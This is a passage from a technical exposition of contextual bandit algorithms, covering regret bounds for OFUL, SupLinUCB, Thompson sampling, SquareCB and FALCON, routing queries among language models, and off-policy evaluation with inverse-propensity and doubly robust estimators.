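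The sum of uncertainties is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ and the bonus weight is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, so multiplying them gives a regret of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius of the ellipsoid, and the other from the number of directions in which the learner has to reduce its uncertainty.

The same determinant can save computation. OFUL is easy to run when it can score a list of actions one by one, but for a continuous set of actions its maximisation is NP-hard in general. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), a preprint of the work, therefore describes a version that repeats the maximisation only when the determinant has doubled. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, that happens at most about 100 times, and the main term of the regret bound rises only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

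### How close are these rates to the limit?

For very large action sets, OFUL's rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 that when the actions can be any point in a suitable $d$-dimensional set, every algorithm has regret of at least order $d\sqrt T$ on some problem.

A learner can achieve lower regret when each round has only $K$ actions. The ellipsoid's radius contains $\sqrt d$ because the ellipsoid covers errors in every direction at once. A learner with $K$ actions needs only $K$ accurate predictions per round, and if its data were independent, a bonus weight that grows with $\sqrt{\log(KT)}$ would be enough. Chu and colleagues get this independence with a more complicated algorithm, SupLinUCB. It sorts past rounds into layers by how uncertain the chosen action's predicted reward was, so that the rewards within a layer don't affect which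 rounds go into it. In each new round, it works through the layers from coarse to fine and discards actions that look clearly worse. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Chu and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for $d^2 \le T$. Their construction runs about $d/2$ separate two-action problems one after another. Each lasts about $2T/d$ rounds, and any learner incurs regret on the order of $\sqrt{T/d}$ in each, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. They needed SupLinUCB to prove the upper bound, but thought plain LinUCB was probably good enough in practice.

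The two rates turn out to be ends of one scale. Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, showed that with $n$ actions per round the best achievable regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\,(\log T)(\log n)},$$

apart from even smaller factors and for $n$ up to $2^{d/2}$. When $n$ is exponential in $d$, $\log n$ is proportional to $d$ and the rate becomes $d\sqrt T$ again, with a logarithmic factor. The $\log T$ is unavoidable because the available actions can change from round to round. An ordinary multi-armed bandit has no such term in its worst-case rate.

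### Linear Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different way of exploring in 1933, for bandits without contexts. In the linear version, the learner starts with a prior for $\theta$. In each round it draws one vector $\tilde\theta$ from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if $\tilde\theta$ were the true $\theta$, and updates the posterior with the reward. It therefore takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. If the prior and the noise are both standard Gaussians, the posterior has mean $\hat\theta_t$ and covariance $V_t^{-1}$, both computed with $\lambda = 1$. The $u_{t,a}$ in LinUCB's bonus is then the posterior standard deviation of action $a$'s expected reward.

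With only A and B available, Thompson sampling's draws for A centre on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.316, and its draws for B centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would therefore choose B about 43% of the time, whereas LinUCB would choose B every time until another reward arrived. This difference may explain why Thompson sampling handled delayed or batched feedback better than other methods in earlier experiments on advertising and news, as Agrawal and Goyal (2012) report in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*.

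Agrawal and Goyal proved the first substantial regret bound for Thompson sampling with contexts. The bound holds even if the prior and the Gaussian noise model are wrong, but it requires widening the posterior by multiplying every standard deviation by $R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}$. Up to logarithms, the regret is then at most the smaller of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and $d\sqrt{T\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of actions. The next table compares the rates for 100 features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

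| Algorithm | Actions per round | Regret bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupLinUCB | $K$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ | 10,000 |
| OFUL | Any number | $d\sqrt T$ | 100,000 |
| Widened Thompson sampling | Any number | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 1,000,000 |

The last value equals the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative in this case. With 100 actions, the alternative bound gives about 215,000, which is still twice OFUL's figure. However, Thompson sampling is easier to compute for large action sets. It only has to maximise a linear function over the actions, which is quick for any set defined by linear constraints, while OFUL's maximisation can be intractable for the same set.

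The bound is looser because random draws are only sometimes optimistic. OFUL's score for the best action is at least its true expected reward whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta$. A random draw can fall below that reward, and the proof only works if draws are high enough with some constant probability. In the worst case, the estimate for the best action is about $\sqrt d$ posterior standard deviations too low. With 20 features that is about 4.5 standard deviations, and a draw from the original posterior is high enough to make up the difference only about four times in a million. Widening the posterior by a factor of $\sqrt d$ makes such draws common. It also spreads out the draws in every other direction, so the learner can overrate a bad action by $\sqrt d$ times as much as OFUL can, which produces the extra factor in the bound.

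In the small example, with $R = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the widening for 10,000 rounds is a factor of 7.4. B then wins 49% of the draws, so the choice is nearly even.

### Does the posterior need widening?

Suppose $\theta$ is drawn from the learner's prior and the noise is as the learner assumes. Thompson sampling without widening then has an average regret over $\theta$, called the Bayesian regret, of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, as Russo and Van Roy proved in 2014. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) recovers the rate as $d\sqrt{T\log T}$. Sampling works well here because the gap between $\tilde\theta$ and the estimate has the same distribution as the gap between the true $\theta$ and the estimate. The open question was whether a similar bound holds for every individual $\theta$.

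Hamidi and Bayati (2020) showed in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that if the prior or the assumed noise is wrong, plain linear Thompson sampling can have regret that grows linearly for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

One of their examples has just three actions, which stay the same in every round. In a simple case of it, there are 300 coefficients, all equal to 1, but the learner's prior is a standard Gaussian centred on 0.

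- The null action has features that are all zero, so it pays 0 on average and provides no information about $\theta$.
- The bad action has a feature of $-0.1$ for each of the first 100 coefficients and pays $-10$.
- The good action has the same 100 negative features plus a feature of $0.1$ for each of the other 200 coefficients, and it pays $+10$.

In a quarter of runs, the learner's first draw favours the bad action. It receives a reward of about $-10$ and lowers its estimates for the first 100 coefficients. It now predicts about $-5$ for both the bad action and the good action, which has the same negative features. The good action looks better than the null action only when a draw is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 1,300 rounds. Until then the learner takes the null action and learns nothing, so the odds never improve. With 1,200 coefficients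 in the same proportions, the wait is about 8 billion rounds.

OFUL doesn't have this problem, because its bonus allows for any coefficient vector up to length $S$. The true vector has a length of about 17, so $S$ must be at least that large, and the resulting bonus would make the good action look attractive immediately.

In Hamidi and Bayati's other example, Thompson sampling fails because the data is less noisy than the learner assumes. The learner first observes each of many coefficients once, then observes one from each pair again, whichever its random draw favours. Ridge estimates start near zero and move towards the truth with more data. Without noise, the larger coefficient in a pair tends to be observed twice, so its estimate gets closer to the truth and the estimates are slightly too high on average. With as much noise as the learner assumes, another effect cancels this bias, because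 the favoured coefficient has often had a high first reward by chance and the second observation corrects for it. Without that correction, the small errors add up across the pairs and can make a good action look terrible if its features are all negative.

*When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) cites a separate example of linear regret without widening, which Zhang published in 2022. In that example, a poor action also gives the learner no information.

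Most problems may not need full widening. Hamidi and Bayati proved that a much smaller factor is enough when the best action's features point in varied directions and the learner's uncertainty is spread fairly evenly over directions. They measure the second condition with a "thinness" coefficient, which is 1 when uncertainty is perfectly even and $\sqrt d$ when all of it lies in one direction. Their modified algorithm computes thinness every round and widens fully only when it is too high. In a simulation with 50 features and 100 random actions per round, thinness stayed near 1 in later rounds, and the modified algorithm performed much more like plain Thompson sampling than like the fully widened version. A designer who doubts the prior could use the same check to decide when to widen fully.

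The widened algorithm's regret does appear to include the extra $\sqrt d$ in its bound. In *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) describe widening as a way of discounting data. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/d$ makes each reward count as $1/d$ of an observation, so with ten features, ten rewards count as one observation. They prove an upper bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$ for this version, and a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for the same amount of discounting. A better rate therefore requires a different algorithm. They mention two that match the $d\sqrt T$ limit. One switches between Thompson sampling and optimism depending on the data so far, and the other, Zhang's "Feel-Good" Thompson sampling, changes the likelihood to favour optimistic models.

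### How much the bounds promise

The rates above leave out constants, which can be large. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state theirs explicitly. If $\lambda$, $R$, $S$ and the greatest length of a feature vector all equal 1, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{regret} \le 4\sqrt{T G}\,\Bigl(1 + \sqrt{G + 2\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr), \qquad G = d\log\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{d}\right).$$

For ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 32,700. Expected rewards in the theorem lie between $-1$ and $1$, so no learner can lose more than 2 per round, or 20,000 in total. The bound falls below this trivial limit of 2 per round only after about 37,000 rounds, and it takes more than 46 million rounds to guarantee an average loss below 0.1 per round.

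Practitioners therefore tend to tune the bonus weight. Li and colleagues warned that the theoretical value may be too large in some applications and that a tuned value may yield more reward. In simulations by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, their smaller confidence sets reduced regret by an order of magnitude compared with the earlier method of Dani, Hayes and Kakade. But if a designer sets the weight below $\alpha_t$, the proof no longer applies.

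An algorithm with a good worst-case rate can also be suboptimal on easier problems. *Truncated LinUCB for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2022) studies problems with finitely many actions and contexts drawn independently from one distribution, conditions similar to those in which greedy learning can succeed. LinUCB explores too much in this setting, and its regret grows faster than necessary in both $d$ and $T$. The truncated version runs LinUCB for a number of rounds proportional to $d\log T$ and then acts greedily. Its regret is of order $d\log T$, which the paper proves is the best possible.

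All these guarantees limit only the total loss. A regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds could mean losing 0.1 in every round, or losing 1 in every tenth round only. LinUCB's losses can be large only where its uncertainty is large, on requests unlike those it has seen before. People with unusual requests may therefore bear more of the loss from exploration. With probability up to $\delta$, the ellipsoid misses $\theta$, and the theorem then puts no limit on the loss.

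Finally, the guarantees depend on the linear formula being right. Suppose the assistant's designer chooses three features: a constant, whether the answer is long, and whether the request is for advice. In this model, a longer answer changes the expected reward by the same amount for both kinds of request. But suppose longer answers actually lower approval by 0.3 for quick questions and raise it by 0.3 for advice. Whatever $\theta$ the learner learns, it will use one style for both and lose 0.15 approvals a round, while its confidence ellipsoid keeps shrinking around a wrong model. A fourth feature, for long answers to advice requests, would fix this, but the designer has to know to include it. Chu and colleagues left open how to compete with the best linear rule when no linear rule predicts the rewards exactly.

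## Can any prediction model drive a contextual bandit?

The linear algorithms get their confidence bonuses from the linear formula, so a designer who predicts rewards with decision trees or a neural network needs another way to explore. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) showed in *Beyond UCB* that the learner can explore without bonuses. Their algorithm, SquareCB, takes reward predictions from any method that predicts well under squared error and turns them into probabilities of choosing each action. Theorists call such a method a "regression oracle" because it predicts a number (regression) and the bandit algorithm treats it as a black box (oracle).

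### From predictions to probabilities

In each round the oracle predicts a reward for every action in the current context. Let $b$ be the action with the highest prediction. SquareCB gives every other action the probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_b - \hat y_a)},$$

where $\hat y_a$ is the predicted reward of action $a$ and $\gamma > 0$ is a number the designer sets. Action $b$ gets the remaining probability. The learner draws an action, observes its reward and passes the result to the oracle as a new training example.

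Suppose there are three actions with predicted rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and $\gamma = 20$. The second action trails by 0.1, so its probability is $1/(3 + 2) = 0.2$. The third trails by 0.4 and gets $1/(3 + 8) = 0.091$, which leaves 0.709 for the first. A larger $\gamma$ makes the learner greedier:

| Predicted reward | γ = 0 | γ = 20 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.709 | 0.944 |
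| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.012 |

Epsilon-greedy would try the second and third actions equally often, however bad the third looked. The inverse-gap rule is older than SquareCB. Naoki Abe and Philip Long proposed it in 1999 for linear rewards, and Foster and Rakhlin later found that the proof hardly uses linearity.

### Why the rule works

The proof compares what the learner loses in a single round with what it can expect to find out about its own errors. Write $f_a$ for the true expected reward of action $a$ and $a^*$ for the action that is really best. Whatever the predictions and the true rewards are, the rule guarantees

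$$\sum_a p(a)\,(f_{a^*} - f_a) \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p(a)\,(\hat y_a - f_a)^2.$$

The left side is the round's expected regret. The last sum is the expected squared error of the prediction for the action the learner takes. So if a round's regret is well above $2K/\gamma$, the learner is likely to take an action whose reward the oracle predicted badly, which gives the oracle an example to learn from.

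To see where the inequality comes from, split the loss from taking action $a$ into three parts:

$$f_{a^*} - f_a = (\hat y_b - \hat y_a) + (\hat y_a - f_a) + (f_{a^*} - \hat y_b).$$

- The predicted gap, $\hat y_b - \hat y_a$, is what the learner knowingly gives up. An action with predicted gap $g$ has probability $1/(K + \gamma g)$, so it contributes less than $1/\gamma$ on average. The $K-1$ actions other than $b$ contribute at most $(K-1)/\gamma$.
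- The difference $\hat y_a - f_a$ is how much the oracle overrates the action taken. Any number $z$ is at most $1/\gamma + \gamma z^2/4$, so this part costs at most $1/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the squared error.
- The difference $f_{a^*} - \hat y_b$ is positive only if the oracle underrates the best action by more than that action's predicted gap, $g^*$. If it underrates the action by $e$, this part equals $e - g^*$. The learner takes the best action with probability $p^*$, and $e$ is at most $1/(\gamma p^*) + \gamma p^* e^2/4$. Under the rule, $1/(\gamma p^*)$ equals $K/\gamma + g^*$, so the $g^*$ cancels and leaves $K/\gamma$ plus a squared-error term. (If the best action is $b$ itself, its gap is zero and its probability is at least $1/K$, which gives the same limit.)

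The constants add up to $2K/\gamma$. The full proof also takes care not to count the squared error of the best action twice.

In the example, suppose the oracle is right about the first two actions but predicts 0.6 too little for the third, which really earns 0.9. The expected regret is $0.709 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.202$. The learner takes the third action with probability 1/11, so the expected squared error is $0.6^2/11 = 0.033$, and the inequality allows a regret of up to $0.3 + 5 \times 0.033 = 0.464$. A greedy learner would take the first action every time and lose 0.2 a round. Because the oracle's prediction for that action is right, the expected squared error would be zero and the learner would never discover the mistake.

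### From one round to a regret bound

Now add up the inequality over $T$ rounds. Let $R_{\text{sq}}(T)$ be a bound on the oracle's own regret, meaning its total squared error minus that of the best model in its class. If the class contains the true reward function (realizability), noise in the rewards adds equally to both totals on average. The difference is then the total squared distance between the predictions and the true expected rewards, which is the quantity in the inequality. Expected regret is therefore at most

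$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}R_{\text{sq}}(T).$$

The two terms are equal when $\gamma = \sqrt{8KT/R_{\text{sq}}(T)}$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2\,K\,T\,R_{\text{sq}}(T)}.$$

For a class of $N$ models, some oracle achieves $R_{\text{sq}}(T) \le 2\log N$, which gives the best possible regret rate of $\sqrt{KT\log N}$. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 models, $\gamma$ is about 108 and the regret bound is 743. An action predicted to be 0.3 worse than the best one is then chosen with a probability of about 3%.

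For linear models with $d$ features, $R_{\text{sq}}(T)$ is about $d\log(T/d)$, and SquareCB's regret is of order $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$. This is worse than SupLinUCB's rate when there are many actions, because SupLinUCB's regret depends on $K$ only through a logarithm. But SquareCB's guarantee holds even when an adversary picks each context in response to the learner's earlier choices.

A designer with very many features can use online gradient descent as the oracle. Its squared-error regret is of order $\sqrt T$ for any number of features, so SquareCB's regret is of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}$. Foster and Rakhlin also show that $T^{3/4}$ is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for neural networks with suitably bounded weights. When $T$ is 10,000, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 100.

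Requiring an algorithm to work with any model class can also increase its regret on easy problems. For a multi-armed bandit with a clear gap between the actions, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Foster and Rakhlin prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for arbitrary model classes if the regret bound depends on the class only through $\log N$. For every $T$, they construct a class of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ models with two actions, noiseless rewards and a gap of 1/4 in every context. Every algorithm still has a regret of at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ on some problem in that class.

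### Ordinary regression and a few refits

SquareCB needs an online oracle, which updates after every round and has a prediction error guarantee that holds for any sequence of examples. Ordinary regression guarantees assume independent examples, but a bandit learner's examples are not independent. Efficient online methods exist only for some model classes. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) notes that the known online method for a general class of $N$ models takes time proportional to $N$ per round.

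Their algorithm, FALCON, uses ordinary least squares instead. It divides the rounds into epochs, fits a model to all past data at the start of each epoch, and uses that model until the epoch ends. Within an epoch it chooses actions by the same rule as SquareCB, with a $\gamma$ that grows roughly as the square root of the number of past rounds. For a finite class, its regret grows at the best possible rate, up to a very slowly growing factor.

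If each epoch ends at twice the round number of the one before, a million rounds take 20 epochs. A designer who knows the total number of rounds $T$ in advance can use fewer. For a million rounds, one schedule in the paper refits the model after rounds 2,000, 63,245, 355,655 and 843,393.

A least-squares fit is only accurate on average over the actions the learner took in the past, and the learner is about to choose differently, so it is surprising that so few refits are enough. The choice rule limits this mismatch. For any policy, the average over contexts of the inverse probability that the learner picks the policy's action is at most $K + \gamma \times$ (the policy's predicted regret). The learner therefore keeps collecting data on every policy that looks nearly optimal. Since $\gamma$ starts small, it also tries less promising policies in the early epochs, before it relies heavily on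 the model.

FALCON requires contexts to be independent draws from one distribution, so unlike SquareCB, it has no guarantee when an adversary picks the contexts. Li, Wang and Zhou proved that a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ is unavoidable for linear bandits in that adversarial setting. With random contexts, a version called FALCON+ avoids this factor and achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{KT(d + \log T)}$, where $\log T$ is added to $d$ instead of multiplying it. FALCON+ works with any regression method that has a known error guarantee, including regularised regression and some neural networks.

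The epochs also let FALCON handle rewards that arrive late or in batches, because it doesn't use an epoch's rewards until the epoch is over. For example, an assistant whose users rate replies the next day could use it without modification, as long as the ratings arrive before the next refit.

### When no model in the class is right

All these bounds rely on realizability. Suppose instead that the closest model in the class gets every expected reward right to within $\varepsilon$. Foster and Rakhlin prove that SquareCB's expected regret is then at most

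$$2\sqrt{K\,T\,R_{\text{sq}}(T)} + 5\,\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T.$$

The last term grows linearly in $T$, so average regret per round no longer shrinks to zero. This is because even the closest model has a squared error of up to $\varepsilon^2$ in every round, which more data can't remove. For this bound, the designer also has to let $\gamma$ level off at about $\sqrt{2K}/\varepsilon$ instead of growing with $T$, so the learner never stops exploring. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma$ levels off at about 200, and an action that seems to trail by 0.1 keeps a probability of about 4.5%.

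The problem is more serious for the assistant whose linear model ignores the interaction between answer length and type of request. The closest linear model predicts 0.65 for both styles on quick questions and 0.55 for both on advice, and each prediction is off by 0.15. The extra term in the bound is $5 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt 2 = 1.06$ per round, which is more than the learner can lose. With this model, the learner actually loses 0.15 per round. The bound is therefore useful only if the model is quite accurate, and the designer has to know roughly how accurate it is in order to set $\gamma$.

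The benchmark here is the best possible policy, not just the best one the model class can express, so some loss linear in $T$ is expected. For linear models with many more actions than features, no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$. Another family of algorithms reweights logged rewards to compete with the best policy in a class without assuming realizability, but they must solve classification problems that are intractable in general, so implementations use heuristics.

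### The bake-off

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested how much exploration is worthwhile on typical data, which worst-case bounds don't show. They used 525 multiclass datasets, five datasets with several correct labels per example, and three with graded costs. They turned each into a bandit problem by treating labels as actions and revealing only whether the chosen label was correct. All the methods used linear models that updated after each example.

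SquareCB did not exist yet. Besides greedy and epsilon-greedy learners, the main competitors were:

- Bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling by training several models on random resamples of the data and following one at random. The tested variant trains one of them on the actual data.
- RegCB, which computes confidence bounds from a regression oracle and includes LinUCB as a special case.
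- Cover-NU, which trains a set of policies to disagree with each other and explores only among the actions they recommend.

The next table gives results on 330 datasets that the researchers did not use for tuning. Each entry is the number of datasets on which the row's method did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

| | vs. RegCB | vs. greedy | vs. Cover-NU | vs. bagging | vs. epsilon-greedy |
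|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | – | +7 | +26 | +49 | +68 |
| Greedy | −7 | – | +10 | +50 | +54 |
| Cover-NU | −26 | −10 | – | +22 | +57 |

RegCB did best even though its worst-case regret is linear, and greedy was a close second without deliberate exploration. Bietti and colleagues suggest that variation in the contexts took the place of deliberate exploration, as in the theory of Bastani and colleagues. But the result is less one-sided than Bastani and colleagues' summary of the study suggested, because the table counts only significant differences and most datasets showed none.

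Greedy's ranking also depended on how costs were coded and which datasets were included. The results above code a correct label as a cost of −1 and a wrong one as 0, so a model that starts out predicting 0 is predicting that every label is wrong, which is a sensible first guess. When the researchers coded the costs as 0 and 1 instead, greedy's deficit against RegCB grew from 7 datasets to 64, and it fell behind Cover-NU as well. The mix of datasets also helped greedy, since 404 of the 525 multiclass datasets had only two actions, and Cover-NU was slightly ahead on held-out datasets with three or more. Greedy did best where prediction was easy or data was plentiful.

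Bietti and colleagues conclude that methods with strong worst-case guarantees often explore too much, so a designer using SquareCB could reasonably try a larger $\gamma$ than the theory prescribes. However, the datasets were stationary and gave immediate, accurate feedback, whereas feedback from people is often delayed or inaccurate. Greedy and the best version of RegCB also choose actions deterministically, which makes their logs much less useful for evaluating other policies later.

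### Choosing which language model should answer

Language-model routing is a recent use of these methods. A router reads each query, picks one of several language models to answer it, and receives only that model's result.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, July 2026) presents a router that builds on SquareCB. The context is a numerical representation of the query. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a weight $\rho$ times its cost in dollars, with the result limited to between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's benchmarks, GPT-4o has an average accuracy of 0.845 and costs about half a cent per query, while GPT-4o mini has 0.808 and costs about a fifteenth as much. If $\rho$ is above roughly 10, GPT-4o mini is the better default, but a router can still gain by identifying queries that suit a different model.

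The router also learns from estimates of rewards it didn't observe. Before deployment, the researchers train a predictor on past benchmark results. After the chosen model answers, the predictor estimates how some of the other models would have scored. If the estimates are accurate and cover $m$ other models per round, the regret bound depends on $K/(m+1)$ instead of $K$. With 18 models and five estimates per round, this quantity falls from 18 to 3.

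Bad estimates can mislead the learner, so the preferred version, CABS-D, runs two learners. One is plain SquareCB, which uses only real rewards, and the other also uses the estimates. CABS-D mixes their choices and gives more weight to whichever has been doing better. The following table shows average rewards with the linear version of CABS-D for values of $\rho$ up to 300.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Linear Thompson sampling | CABS-D | LinUCB with full feedback |
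|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.382 | 0.502 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| RouterBench | 0.451 | 0.651 | 0.675 | 0.684 |
| SPROUT | 0.587 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.796 |

The last column is a reference point that a real router couldn't reach without running every model on every query. Across all values of $\rho$, CABS-D beat the strongest competing online method by an average of 7.0% on the first benchmark, 2.3% on the second and 0.8% on the third. Some of this gain comes from the predictor's extra training data rather than better exploration, since Thompson sampling and the other standard bandit methods had no reward estimates to learn from.

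Running two learners mattered. When Sridhar and colleagues corrupted the estimates on RouterBench so that good models looked worse and bad ones better, CABS-D still had lower regret than LinUCB. The version that pooled real and estimated rewards in a single learner did worse than LinUCB at medium and high values of $\rho$, even without corruption.

On RouterBench and SPROUT, CABS-D performed better with linear models than with neural networks at every level of cost sensitivity. This can happen because, under SquareCB's guarantee, regret depends on how quickly the oracle's predictions become accurate, and a more flexible model may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

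Being able to change the oracle is still useful to engineers. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (October 2026) adapts SquareCB to problems with even weaker feedback. One of its tests routes 12,648 reading-comprehension questions between a small Qwen model and a larger Llama model. The paper notes that engineers can switch to a nonlinear predictor without changing the routing rule.

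## How can untried choices be judged from logged data?

An engineer replacing a working system usually has a log from the old one and wants to know how a new policy would have done on the same traffic. The log contains the reward for every action the old system took, but not for the different actions the new policy would have taken, so the engineer can't calculate the new policy's performance directly.

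Averaging over only the rounds where the old and new policies agree can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of an assistant's requests are for advice and half are quick questions, and its old policy gave long answers to 90% of the advice requests and 10% of the quick questions. Users approve of long answers 70% of the time for advice and 50% of the time for quick questions. Long answers then have a 68% approval rate in the log, because most of them were given to advice requests. A new policy that always gave long answers would get only 60%.

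### Weighting by the inverse propensity

The engineer can correct for this if the old system chose at random and recorded its propensities. Each of the $n$ records then holds a context $x_t$, an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ and a propensity $p_t$. The inverse-propensity estimate of a policy's average reward is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{r_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t) = a_t\}}{p_t}.$$

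The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. To see that the estimate is unbiased, fix a round's context and its full list of rewards, and let $p$ be the probability that the old system takes the new policy's action, $\pi(x)$. The round's expected contribution is

$$p \cdot \frac{r(\pi(x))}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = r(\pi(x)),$$

which is exactly what the new policy would have earned. The proof needs correct propensities above zero, but no model of the rewards.

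For example, suppose the old system showed reply B with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and B earned 30 approvals. Each approval gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, so the estimate for "always B" is $30 \times 10/1{,}000 = 0.30$. In the assistant's log, long answers to quick questions also get a weight of 10, and long answers to advice requests get a weight of $1/0.9$. The estimate for "always long" is then 0.6 on average, which is the correct value.

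### Small propensities and missing actions

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. If B's true approval rate is $q$ and its propensity is always $p$, the variance of the estimate is $(q/p - q^2)/n$. For $q = 0.3$ and 1,000 rounds, this gives:

| Propensity of B | Expected number of times shown | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.17 |
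| 0.001 | 1 | 0.55 |

The estimate of 0.30 for B therefore has a 95% range of roughly 0.19 to 0.41. With a propensity of 0.001, the estimate is zero in about three logs out of four, and a single approval raises it to 1. Capping the weights reduces the variance but makes the estimate too low on average.

If B's propensity is zero, the log is the same whether B would have pleased everyone or no one. The formula counts those rounds as zero reward. LinUCB's logs have this problem because every action it doesn't take has a propensity of zero.

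A designer who expects to evaluate new policies later should therefore give every plausible action some minimum probability, even though this increases regret.

### Adding a reward model

Another approach is to fit a model to the logged rewards and average its predictions for the new policy's actions. This usually has much less variance, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches:

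$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_t, \pi(x_t)) + \frac{(r_t - \hat r(x_t,a_t))\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}}{p_t}\right].$$

The first term is the model's prediction, $\hat r$. The second uses the logged rewards to correct the model's errors, weighted by inverse propensity.

Suppose the old system happened to show B 120 times instead of the expected 100, and B earned 36 approvals. The inverse-propensity estimate rises to 0.36, although B's approval rate in the log is still 30%. If the model predicts 0.25 for B, the predicted total for 120 showings is 30 approvals. The correction is then $(36 - 30)/0.1/1{,}000 = 0.06$, and the doubly robust estimate is $0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31$.

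The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right. If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of their errors. This helps when the propensities are also uncertain, for example because nobody recorded them and the engineer has to estimate them. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for B when the truth is 0.3, and the engineer uses a propensity of 0.125 when the truth is 0.1. The model alone is off by 0.1 and the inverse-propensity estimate by 0.06, but the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.02.

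When the propensities are exact, the doubly robust estimate improves on the inverse-propensity estimate by reducing variance. The inverse-propensity estimate's variance includes a term proportional to $\frac{1-p}{p}$ times the squared expected reward, and the doubly robust estimate replaces that reward with the model's error. The model therefore helps if its error is smaller in size than the expected reward, but it can't remove the randomness of the rewards. For yes-or-no approvals with a true approval rate of 0.3 and a propensity of 0.01, a model that is off by 0.05 reduces the standard error by only about 16%. The reduction is larger when the context nearly determines the outcome.

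Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome for one random label per example. They then estimated the error rate of a trained classifier. The table shows how far off those estimates typically were (the root mean squared error) for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Reward model alone | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
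| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

On the tiny glass dataset, even a biased model's estimate beat the inverse propensity estimate. The doubly robust estimate made a bigger difference when the researchers used it to train new classifiers. With one training method, the error rate on handwritten digits fell from 64% to 9%. In a test on visits to a web portal, the doubly robust estimate reduced estimation error by 13.6% on average.

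If an action's propensity is zero, the correction term is always zero and the doubly robust estimate relies entirely on the model's guess.

### Exp4

A learner can also reweight rewards after every round and use the results to choose its next action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) introduced Exp4, which does this for a set of $N$ policies, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. A compact version in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) uses losses, $\ell_t = 1 - r_t$. For deterministic policies, each round goes as follows:

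1. Exp4 gives each policy a probability proportional to $\exp(-\eta \hat L(\pi))$, where $\hat L(\pi)$ is the policy's total estimated loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate.
2. It draws a policy and takes the action that policy recommends. The action's propensity $p_t(a_t)$ is the total probability of all the policies that recommend it.
3. It observes the loss and adds $\ell_t/p_t(a_t)$ to the estimated loss of every policy that recommended the action.

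Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities for its four policies and receives an advice request. "Always long" and "match the style to the request" both recommend a long answer, so the long answer's propensity is 0.5. If the assistant gives a long answer and the user disapproves, the estimated loss of both policies rises by 2. With $\eta = 0.1$, their probabilities fall from 0.25 to about 0.225 each, and the other two rise to about 0.275 each.

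The regret bound starts from a standard inequality for exponential weights:

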